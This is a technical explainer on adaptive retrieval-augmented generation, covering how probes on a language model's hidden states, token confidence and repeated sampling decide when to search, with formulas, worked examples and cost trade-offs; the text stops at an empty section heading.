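# Predicting from hidden states when a language model needs outside information, and the limits set by closed APIs

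## What does it mean for a language model to need outside information?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and encodes many facts in them. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can recall from its weights alone, with no document in its input. A model can easily answer "Paris is the capital of what?", an example from *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024), from parametric knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) mentions a question that no set of weights can answer, "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?"

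Their paper also named the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or database and placing them in the model's input, and in RAG the model uses those documents to write its answer. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and stored a vector, a list of numbers representing the content, for each one. A second network turned the question into a vector too, and the system gave the language model the best-matching passages along with the question. Swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia changed what the system could answer, without retraining. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested a simpler version that just added retrieved Wikipedia text to the question, and smaller models improved considerably.

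A basic RAG system searches for every question, including the one about Paris. Adaptive retrieval decides for each question whether to search. One way to do this is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the network computes as it processes a question. The probe predicts whether the model will answer incorrectly without help, and the system searches only when a wrong answer seems likely. The probe needs access to those internal numbers, which providers of closed models generally don't share.

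### Why not search every time?

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list charges $10 for 1,000 web searches, and the customer also pays for the fetched text at the model's normal rate per token. A service that handles a million questions a day and searches once for each would spend $10,000 a day on search fees, plus the charge for the fetched text.

Retrieval also takes time. Jeong and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per question when their system answered without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several rounds of searching and reasoning. The absolute times are specific to one research set-up from 2024, but designers care about the delay because the relative differences are so large.

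Less obviously, retrieval can also make a model less accurate. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma-2B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, on the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model answered 45.4% of the questions correctly unaided, but only 38.8% with a single retrieval before each answer. With the retrieved passages in its input, it gave wrong answers to 18% of the questions it had got right unaided. In the same test, retrieval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%.

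A misleading passage can cause a model to answer wrongly even when the correct passage is also in its input. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, a passage that contained the answer, then added a second that was on topic but misleading. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 11 points. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The misleading one, which another language model wrote for the test, mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* but described the song's link to that film as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A better search engine does not fix this, because the irrelevant passages that rank highest are also the most misleading. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts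 the results by relevance, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting.

Retrieval can also do other kinds of harm. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) reports a stress test with mental-health questions written to provoke unsafe replies. Searching for every question raised the overall failure rate, while a selective system failed about as often as a model that never searched. This is a modest success, because the selective system searched for only 7.5% of the questions and so behaved almost like the model without search.

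### Three things that "need" can mean

Writers on adaptive retrieval use "need" to mean three different things: the model's unaided answer would be wrong, retrieval would make the answer right, or the model will search if it has a search tool. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

Unaided error is the easiest of these to measure, by having the model answer without tools and grading the result. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, label each task by whether the model succeeds without a tool. But a single attempt can mislead. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model's output may change with the phrasing of the question or the method of choosing words, and that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a correct one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals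 the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore ask each question ten times with some randomness in the model's output, and count the model as needing help if it fails even once. Under either rule, need depends on both the question and the model. A weaker model may fail a question that a strong model answers reliably, so no single list of "hard questions" can serve for both.

A model that answers a question wrongly without retrieval will not necessarily answer it correctly with retrieval. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model answered 10.6% correctly with no retrieval and 10.0% with one retrieval per question. If an unaided error counts as needing help, the model needed help on nearly nine questions in ten, but one search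 per question did not improve its accuracy overall. The search may return the wrong pages, or the model may fail to combine the right ones. A perfect detector of unaided errors would have preserved the answers that were right without a search. But it would have triggered searches on almost nine-tenths of MuSiQue, and at most about one in nine of those searches could have repaired an error, since only 10.0% of all answers were correct with retrieval. The detector could have helped more on SQuAD, a set of simpler questions on which retrieval raised the same model's accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2%.

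A model does not always search when it needs outside information, and it sometimes searches when it does not. Cheng and colleagues gave four models a search tool and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Without the tool, Qwen3-8B answered 602 of the questions correctly every time and could not reliably answer the other 215. It searched for 108 of the 602 and only 69 of the 215. Across the four models, the decision to search did not match the measured need on 31% to 42% of questions.

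Most probes in this field are trained on labels that record whether the model answers incorrectly without outside information. They therefore predict errors, and showing that they also predict whether a search would help requires separate evidence.

### Where the warning can come from

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector and mixes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Gemma-2B has 18 layers, so a ten-token question produces 180 hidden states. The model uses the last layer's vector for the last token to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

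Each stage of this process offers a possible trigger for retrieval, and the existing methods fall into five families:

- A classifier can judge the question's text alone, as in Adaptive-RAG, where a separate and smaller language model sorts questions into those that call for no retrieval, one retrieval or several.
- Token probabilities can serve as a measure of doubt: FLARE, the method of Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in it has a probability below a set limit, while DRAGIN, by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, multiplies the uncertainty at each token by the attention that later tokens pay to it and ignores common words such as "the".
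- The system can ask the model, either by requesting a judgement about whether it needs a tool or, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, by having it write a special marker that starts a search.
- Repeated sampling compares several answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning; one such method, Rowen, checks whether the answers agree in English and Chinese.
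- Hidden states can feed a probe, as in Probing-RAG, which reads them from several layers in the middle and later parts of the network.

These families differ in how many calls to the language model they need and what access they require. Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted between 29 and 80 calls per question for the versions of Rowen, and two or fewer for simple scores based on token probabilities. Anyone who can send a question and read the reply can sample repeatedly, but a probe requires access to the hidden states.

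### What a probe computes

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool use, describes the standard kind of linear probe: a logistic regression on "frozen" hidden states, meaning that the language model stays exactly as it was. Write **h** for the hidden state. The probe has one weight for each number in **h**, collected in a vector **w**, and one extra number b. Its output is

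p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product **w** · **h** multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, including b, to a value between 0 and 1, which the designer can read as the estimated probability that the model needs outside information. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, −1), and training produced weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the system would search. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same and takes negligible computation compared with running the language model.

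The vector **w** is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it. The probe can only succeed if a flat boundary already separates the hidden states for most questions the model will get right from those for most questions it will get wrong. Some systems, including Probing-RAG, use a probe with one hidden layer of its own, which can draw a curved boundary.

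### How to score a probe

Accuracy, the share of questions that the probe classifies correctly, is often a poor measure. If a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate, even though it never triggers a search. A probe that catches 60 of the 100 failures and raises 90 false alarms is more useful, but it is only 87% accurate because it makes 130 mistakes, counting the 40 failures it misses.

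The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this imbalance. With TP and TN for the correct predictions of need and of no need, and FP and FN for false alarms and missed cases,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. The probe in the example has TP = 60, TN = 810, FP = 90 and FN = 40, which gives 0.42. For the constant prediction, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Cheng and colleagues use this measure because their own labels are unbalanced. They regard 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good and anything above that as good to strong.

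Both measures depend on the decision threshold the designer sets, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that needs help than to a randomly chosen one that does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC even when all its scores are far too high. A threshold of 0.5 would then send nearly every question to the search engine.

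### An early precedent

The idea that a network can forecast its own errors is older than most of these systems. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and recorded the share that were right. They then trained a new output on the model to predict that share from the last token of the question. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. Training on trivia alone carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for Lambada, a test in which the model completes a passage of a story.

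The most important result for retrieval came from asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it could answer correctly. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although training had included only questions without added text. In a test with mathematical word problems, useful hints raised the estimate and hints from unrelated problems lowered it, which suggests that the effect depends on what the added text contains. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model. The estimate thus responded, imperfectly, to whether the input contained enough information for an answer, which would make it useful to a system both before and after a search.

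Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire network together with the new output, so the hidden states could change to suit the task. A probe uses only the hidden states the model already produces.

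## How does a probe turn hidden states into a decision to retrieve?

The probe defined above takes one vector and returns one score, but a single question produces many hidden states. The designer has to choose which tokens and layers to read, how to merge them, and how high the score must be before the system searches. Probing-RAG lets the model write a complete answer and then reads its hidden states, while Probe&Prefill, from Sun and colleagues, reads the hidden state of the last prompt token before the model writes anything.

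### Probing-RAG reads a draft answer

Probing-RAG first has the model answer without documents. The prompt shows four solved examples, each a short rationale followed by an answer, and the model follows the same format. When Baek and colleagues asked "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?", the model wrote a sentence about the album and answered 1990, but the dataset's answer is 2000.

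The system then collects the hidden states of the rationale and answer, leaving out those of the prompt. If the rationale and answer have u tokens in total, and **h**(l, t) is the hidden state of token t at layer l, the system averages over the tokens:

**m**(l) = (1/u) · [**h**(l, 1) + **h**(l, 2) + … + **h**(l, u)].

This gives one vector per layer, however long the answer is. Normalisation then shifts and rescales the numbers in **m**(l) to keep them in a consistent range. The result, **x**(l), goes into a small network with one hidden layer:

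(call(l), pass(l)) = **W**₂ · f(**W**₁ · **x**(l) + **b**₁) + **b**₂.

Training sets the weights **W** and **b**, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The two outputs are logits, scores that can take any positive or negative value. A high call logit favours searching, and a high pass logit favours keeping the draft.

Each layer that the system reads has its own probe. Baek and colleagues placed probes at every second layer of Gemma-2B from the 6th, skipping the first third of the network because earlier research had found mostly low-level information there. Their comparison of layers runs from the 6th to the 14th, which makes five probes. The system adds the five call logits to get C and the five pass logits to get P. It searches if

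C + θ > P,

where θ is the decision threshold. Suppose the draft about the Poison album produced these invented logits:

| Layer | Call | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The probes at layers 6 and 8 favour keeping the draft, and the other three favour searching. With θ = 0 the system searches, because 4.1 is more than 3.3. With θ = −1 the left side falls to 3.1, and the system returns the wrong answer, 1990.

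When the system searches, it sends the question and the draft to BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The five best passages go into the prompt, the model writes a new rationale and answer, and the same probes read the new hidden states. If the totals are 2.6 for call and 5.0 for pass, the system stops and returns the new answer. Otherwise it searches again, up to a fixed number of rounds, and adds the earlier passages to the query. In one of the paper's examples, the system answered "Ezzard Charles was a world champion in which sport?" without searching. It searched three times before naming Nelson Rockefeller as the vice president in a question about a committee on minority employment in the news media.

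A higher θ therefore means more searches. One sentence in the paper's main text gives θ the opposite sign, but the algorithm, appendix and threshold results agree with the rule above.

For a single probe, the difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds that the model needs help, so θ = 0 is a cut-off of 50%, θ = 1 is a cut-off of 27% and θ = −1 is a cut-off of 73%. This interpretation fails when the system adds logits from several layers, because adding them multiplies the odds as if each layer provided independent evidence. Five probes that each put the chance of need at 60% would give a combined figure of 88%, even though all five read the same tokens in the same network. The total is useful for ranking questions but not as a probability.

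### Probe&Prefill reads the question

Probe&Prefill makes the retrieval decision before the model generates an answer. Since information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, the last prompt token is the only one whose hidden states can reflect the whole prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two more reasons to read the hidden states at this position. The final one is one step away from the probabilities for the first word of the answer, and generated text can't affect any of them.

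Hidden states at the last prompt token contain information about an answer the model has not yet written. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe on these states from 444 programming tasks to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone.

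Sun and colleagues join the last token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector **x**. For Qwen3-4B, this means 37 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or 94,720 numbers in total. After putting each number on a common scale, they apply logistic regression:

z = **w** · **x** + b, and p = σ(z / T).

T is a constant called the temperature, set to 2. The score p estimates the chance that the model will fail without a tool, whether the tool is a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code.

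Like Probing-RAG with its five separate probes, Probe&Prefill adds up a score from each layer, because the dot product **w** · **x** is the sum of one dot product per layer. The main difference is in training. Probing-RAG trains its probes separately and weights their scores equally, while Probe&Prefill learns all the weights together in a single regression, which can discount a layer that only repeats another.

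The system then uses p to choose the first words of the model's reply, called a response prefix. If p is below the threshold τ, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If p is above τ, it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there, either answering or writing its own search query.

The prefix is only a suggestion, and some models don't follow it. Sun and colleagues counted tool calls on 2,250 test tasks. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 2,216 to 657, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 2,976 to 2,804. They also tried a "hard" prefix, which commits the model to a tool call or a final answer by starting the reply in that exact format. With that prefix, raising τ cut the Llama model's calls from 3,609 to 366. But the hard prefix also prevents the model from correcting the probe's mistakes. At τ = 0.5, Qwen3-4B answered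 88.5% of the tasks correctly with the original, soft prefix and 81.7% with the hard one, with a similar number of calls.

These counts also confirm that a higher τ means fewer tool calls. This follows from the paper's rule, since fewer scores exceed a higher τ, but it contradicts the paper's description of the method, which says that a lower τ skips more calls.

### What each design saves

Probing-RAG can skip the search, but it always generates a draft answer first. When the probes accept the draft, as they did for 57% of questions with Gemma-2B, it becomes the final answer and no work is wasted. When they reject it, the model has to write another. Sun and colleagues put the usual time to generate a token at 5 to 50 milliseconds, so a discarded 60-token draft would add between 0.3 and 3 seconds, on top of the search itself. The draft's words do go into the search query, which may help BM25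 find the right page.

Probe&Prefill does not need a draft answer. It uses the hidden states that a language model already produces when it processes the whole prompt, before it writes anything. Copying them and computing the score took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds across six models, less than 1% of the time needed to process a typical prompt and far less than one web search takes. The drawback is that the probe has to predict the result from the question alone, without the model's answer.

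### Where to put the threshold

A cut-off of 50% seems natural but has no special status. Let p be the chance that the unaided answer is wrong. Suppose that a search repairs a share s of wrong answers and spoils a share d of right ones, and that its cost is worth a fraction c of one correct answer. Searching pays if the expected repairs exceed the expected damage plus the cost:

p · s > (1 − p) · d + c, which gives p > (d + c) / (s + d).

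Suppose a free search engine corrects 40% of the model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. The system should then search whenever p, the estimated probability that the model's answer is wrong, is above 0.2. If the engine corrects only 10% of wrong answers, the threshold rises to 0.5, and any fee raises it further. The best threshold therefore depends on the search engine and the documents as well as on the probe.

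The best threshold θ also depends on the questions. As Baek and colleagues raised θ from −2 to 2, accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, rose from 32.3% to 38.9%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, it fell from 44.3% to 41.3%. Accuracy on TriviaQA peaked at θ = 1. A company that tuned θ on one kind of question and then served another could easily do worse than with the default of zero.

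The formula above also requires p to be an honest probability. The summed logits of Probing-RAG are not, and the temperature in Probe&Prefill changes p without adding any information. Dividing z by T pulls every p towards 0.5 but leaves the ranking of questions alone. The system predicts a need for tools when

z > T · ln(τ / (1 − τ)),

so T and τ are really one control. With τ = 0.9, for example, the score z must exceed 2.2 if T is 1 and 4.4 if T is 2. Qwen3-4B made 931 and 657 calls at these settings. At τ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the temperature has no effect. In practice, the designer runs the system on held-out questions at several settings and picks the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost.

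### Checking again after the search

The probe in Probe&Prefill decides whether to retrieve documents but does not check whether they helped. Probing-RAG checks after each search, but if the check fails, it can only search again with a longer query. *Skill-RAG* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this failed. Asked when the new *My Hero Academia* film comes out, Probing-RAG first found the release dates for the United States and Canada, but the dataset's expected answer was the date of the Japanese premiere. Probing-RAG then added the earlier text to its query, and the second search returned pages about a Japanese rock band. The results of a third search were even further off topic.

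Skill-RAG keeps the probes and changes what happens after a failure. It reads the hidden states of the rationale and answer, as Probing-RAG does, at each layer in the last two-thirds of the network. When the probes reject an answer that the model wrote with documents in its input, a second component, the router, receives the question, the failed answer and the documents. The router works by prompting a language model, and it chooses one of four actions:

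- rewrite the query in words that the documents are more likely to use;
- split a question with several steps into smaller ones;
- search for a specific missing fact;
- give up, if no search seems likely to help.

For the film, the router chose to rewrite the query, which became "My Hero Academia Two Heroes Japan release date 2018". The next search found the premiere date, 5 July 2018, and the probes accepted the answer. The probes need no extra call to the language model, but a router that works by prompting has to run a language model each time, although Wei and colleagues say that neither probing nor routing needs an extra call.

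Skill-RAG also averages the probes' probabilities across layers instead of adding their logits, which limits the influence of any one layer. If four probes have a call logit 0.5 below their pass logit and the fifth has one 3 above, adding the logits favors a search, but the average probability of a call is 0.49, just below an even chance.

After a search, a probe can also check whether the retrieved documents contain enough consistent evidence to answer the question. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a question with five documents and trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. They replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models could not answer from parametric knowledge. The probes classified between 69% and 91% of cases correctly, compared with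 33% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies got 36%, so differences in vocabulary do not explain the result. However, the researchers made each contradictory case by adding a copy of the correct document with the answer changed, so a probe could succeed by detecting two nearly identical documents rather than the contradiction between them. Contradictions between independently written web pages would be a harder test.

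All of these probes estimate whether an answer is right or whether the evidence suffices. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) instead predicts the gain from retrieval, which is the quantity in the threshold formula. It runs the model over the question with and without the retrieved text, in parallel, and predicts the difference in answer quality from the two final hidden states, without generating any text. The system must search before it can make this prediction, so it can avoid the harm from bad documents but not the search fee. Training also adjusts the language model through a small set of added weights, so the method is not strictly a probe.

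### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

A model can fail because it never learned a fact or because it learned several competing versions. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a separate probe for each cause. Its example of missing knowledge is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club that training texts rarely mention. For Chelsea, a famous club that changes coaches often, the training texts contain many names, and the model has to pick one.

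The first probe would predict how many times the fact appears in the training data. The second would predict the entropy of the competing answers,

H = −Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of mentions that give answer i. If every text names the same coach, H is 0. If four coaches share the mentions equally, H is 2. The system would search when the predicted count is low. When the entropy is high, it would instead have the model reason at greater length, listing the coaches and choosing the most recent.

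The distinction is appealing because the second response requires no search, but the Chelsea example shows a weakness. If the club has hired a new coach since the training data ended, the model can't find the name by reasoning. The probes would still detect plenty of knowledge with some conflict, so the model would reason when it should search. It is also still unknown whether the two probes work. Dey and colleagues tested the general idea of searching only when uncertain, but used two existing uncertainty scores instead of the probes.

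### CtrlA watches confidence word by word

The methods described so far assess a whole question or answer, but a long answer, such as a biography, may need retrieval for only one fact in eleven. CtrlA (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores every token as the model generates it.

It also does without need labels. Liu and colleagues ran the same statements through the model twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be a confident person and once after an instruction to pretend to be an unconfident one. Subtracting one set of hidden states from the other leaves the effect of the instruction. At each layer they then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce these differences to a single direction **v**(l). The confidence score of token k is its average alignment with that direction over the L layers:

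s(k) = (1/L) · [**h**(1, k) · **v**(1) + … + **h**(L, k) · **v**(L)].

The system rescales each token's score relative to earlier tokens and searches if the result falls below a threshold τ for any token that introduces new information, ignoring words such as "the". In the paper's example, the model begins a biography of the physicist Eugene Parker by writing that he was born in Chicago. The score drops, the system searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the correct birthplace, Houghton, Michigan. Because the score measures confidence rather than the need to search, a higher τ leads to more searches, whereas a higher threshold in Probe&Prefill leads to fewer.

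Liu and colleagues derived a second direction in the same way, from instructions to be honest or dishonest. At every token, they add a small multiple of this honesty direction to the hidden states, which makes the model more willing to admit ignorance. But the model can write "I don't know" with complete confidence, so CtrlA needs a separate rule that recognises the wording of a refusal and starts a search.

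The confidence direction is harder to interpret than a probe trained on errors. It captures the difference between playing a confident speaker and an unconfident one, and a model may state a falsehood in a confident voice. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions, it indicated low confidence on 42 of the 50 unanswerable ones and 3 of the 50 answerable ones. But the unanswerable questions came from a collection of questions with no definite answer, so a search could not settle them either. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the direction can detect when a model does not know an ordinary fact.

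### SeaKR compares hidden states across repeated answers

*SEAKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden states across repeated generations instead of using a trained probe or a special direction. It samples 20 continuations of the same prompt, with some randomness, and takes the middle-layer hidden state of the end-of-text token from each. The 20 vectors should be similar if the model has learned the answer and point in different directions if it has not.

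To measure the spread, SeaKR computes the dot product of every pair of vectors and arranges the results in a 20-by-20 table, called a Gram matrix. The determinant of this matrix is the uncertainty score U, after a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Two vectors of length 1 are enough to see why it works. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the determinant is

1 · 1 − c · c = 1 − c².

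U is 0 when the vectors are identical and 1 when they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 gives a U of about 0.10, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.96. The system searches if U exceeds a threshold, which Yao and colleagues chose using a set of development questions.

Comparing hidden states has an advantage over comparing the sampled texts, since two answers may mean the same thing in different words. Besides deciding whether to search, SeaKR uses the score to choose a passage. It tries each of the top three passages in the prompt and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. It chooses between two ways of composing the final answer by the same criterion.

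SeaKR needs 20 generations for every decision, though a server can run them in parallel. It will also miss errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it 20 times with nearly the same hidden states, so U will be low. A probe trained on the model's mistakes might learn to recognise such cases.

### Which layers to read

Sun and colleagues compared probes on all layers with probes on only the middle or the last layer. The figures are AUROC on the 2,250 test tasks:

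| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Using all layers worked best for every model, beating the better of the middle and last layers by 0.024 to 0.033. The middle layer beat the last layer in four of the six models. The comparison included no other single layers, so one of them might close part of the gap.

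The evidence from Probing-RAG is weaker. Average accuracy over five question sets was 35.2% with a probe at layer 6 alone and 35.5% with all five probes. The extra probes raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The two systems may also have differed in how readily they searched, as well as in which layers they read. The five-probe results are identical to those Probing-RAG reports for θ = −1. If θ was also −1 for the single probe, it had a larger effect relative to one probe's logits than to the sum of five.

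Huq and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of their 16 models and found that the best one was in the middle region for most of them. Two models with unusual designs behaved differently. They also tried reading the attention weights and the output of each layer's feed-forward block, one of the two blocks that update a hidden state. The complete hidden state usually worked better, as expected, since it already includes what both blocks have added. For CtrlA, Liu and colleagues tried adding the honesty direction at 45 combinations of layers, and those concentrated in the middle of the network worked best.

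For some tasks, earlier layers work better than middle ones. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) used a probe to identify which news sources a question mentions, so that the system could search only those, and layers 1 to 4 worked best. Spotting a name is little more than matching words, which the network can do early, whereas judging whether it can answer takes more processing. Since a linear probe takes seconds to train, it is worth testing every layer when the model or the kind of question is new.

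### Which tokens to read

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls the two main reading points "to-be-generated", before the answer exists, and "second-last-token", after the model has processed the answer. The choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each requires, as the comparison of Probing-RAG and Probe&Prefill shows. At either point, the designer can use the hidden state of a single token or combine those of several.

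Probing-RAG averages hidden states across tokens, which gives every token the same weight. If a 60-token rationale ends with the wrong answer "1990", the tokens of the date contribute only a small part of the average. Reading a single token avoids this problem but depends on the network having gathered the relevant information at that position. *ReLope* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, compared fixed positions and layers and found that the last token worked best.

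The same study describes a compromise, in which the probe learns which tokens matter. It gives each token t a weight that depends on the match between its hidden state and a trained vector **q**:

a(t) = exp(**q** · **h**(t)) / [exp(**q** · **h**(1)) + … + exp(**q** · **h**(n))].

The probe reads the weighted average of the hidden states. If **q** starts near zero, the weights are about equal at first, and training then shifts weight to the more useful tokens. Learning **q** adds only as many trainable numbers as there are in one hidden state.

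### Linear or nonlinear

Baek and colleagues used a probe with a hidden layer in Probing-RAG, and Sun and colleagues used logistic regression in Probe&Prefill. Neither paper compares the two types on the same hidden states. Most of the Probing-RAG probes were right about 70% of the time, and the linear probes in Probe&Prefill were right 85% to 89% of the time, but these scores don't show which type is better because the models and tasks differed. Sun and colleagues also designed many of their tasks to be clearly easy or clearly impossible without a tool.

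The linear results show that a curved boundary is often unnecessary. A linear probe also trains faster and has fewer settings to tune, but it can still have far more weights than training examples. Sun and colleagues used 94,720 numbers from Qwen3-4B as inputs and had only 900 training tasks, so they penalised large weights. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* instead compresses each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before applying logistic regression, so the probe stays linear and has only 17 parameters to fit.

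## What must the probe's training data contain?

Each training example pairs a hidden state (or an average of several) with a need label, which records whether the model needed outside help. To make an example, the designer asks the model a question with a known answer, stores the hidden states and grades the reply against that answer. The grade serves as the label, so nobody has to judge by hand which questions look hard.

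Baek and colleagues drew the questions for Probing-RAG from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last of which has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model answered each question once unaided and once with five retrieved passages in its input, and each answer became a separate example. Correct answers got the label 1, meaning no retrieval was necessary, and wrong answers got 0. For example, the unaided model earned a 1 for correctly naming the track in the American Midwest that hosts a 500-mile race every May. With passages, it got a 0 for answering "Yes" to a question about two New York towers whose reference answer was "No". The final set has 26,060 training examples, half of them right answers and half wrong, plus 500 validation examples for choosing when to stop training.

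Baek and colleagues suggest that answering every question both with and without retrieved documents helps the probe learn when retrieval improves accuracy. The labels only weakly support this, because each one marks a single answer as right or wrong, and none records that a question went from wrong to right after retrieval. The mixture does prepare the probes to judge both kinds of answer, which Probing-RAG requires because it runs the probes again after every search.

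### What a correctness label misses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without retrieval, with these invented results:

| Without retrieval | With retrieval | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 35 |

The model gets 45 right if it never searches and 50 if it always does. A perfect correctness probe, which detects every unaided error, triggers 55 searches. The model keeps its 45 right answers and corrects 20 others, reaching 65. A perfect benefit probe, which detects only the errors that searching would correct, also gets the model to 65, but with 20 searches.

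The other 35 searches achieve nothing. At OpenAI's price, wasting searches at this rate would cost a service with a million questions a day $3,500 daily. A system that keeps searching until its probe accepts an answer wastes even more, because with a limit of three rounds, the same 35 questions could take 105 searches. In Skill-RAG, Wei and colleagues address this by letting the router end the search early.

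If the budget allows only 20 searches, the choice of label also affects accuracy. A correctness probe cannot distinguish the 20 repairable errors from the 35 others, so 20 searches spread at random over the 55 would repair about 7. The system would then get 52 questions right, instead of the 65 it would get if all 20 searches went to repairable errors.

The real proportions can be worse than in this example. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2B answered 28.0% of questions correctly unaided and 28.2% with one retrieval. Baek and colleagues found that, of the questions it could answer unaided, it still got 73.8% right with retrieval. These figures imply that, of 100 questions, roughly 21 were right either way, 7 right only without retrieval, 8 right only with it and 64 wrong either way. A perfect correctness probe would therefore trigger 72 searches to correct 8 answers. The estimate is rough because the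 figures may come from different samples of questions.

In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model that could choose when to search did so on 194 (38.8%) of the 500 competition math problems in MATH-500. On those 194 problems, it gained 25 right answers and lost 25 compared with a version that never searched. The grade was the same on the other 144 problems.

A model's uncertainty helps identify the questions on which retrieval matters. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) scores each question +1 if retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the grade stays the same. It compares these scores with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Most of the questions that retrieval affected had high uncertainty, and few of the errors that retrieval could fix were made with high confidence. But the uncertain questions included both answers that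 retrieval corrected and answers that it made wrong, so uncertainty can show that retrieval would matter without showing whether it would help.

### Training on the benefit

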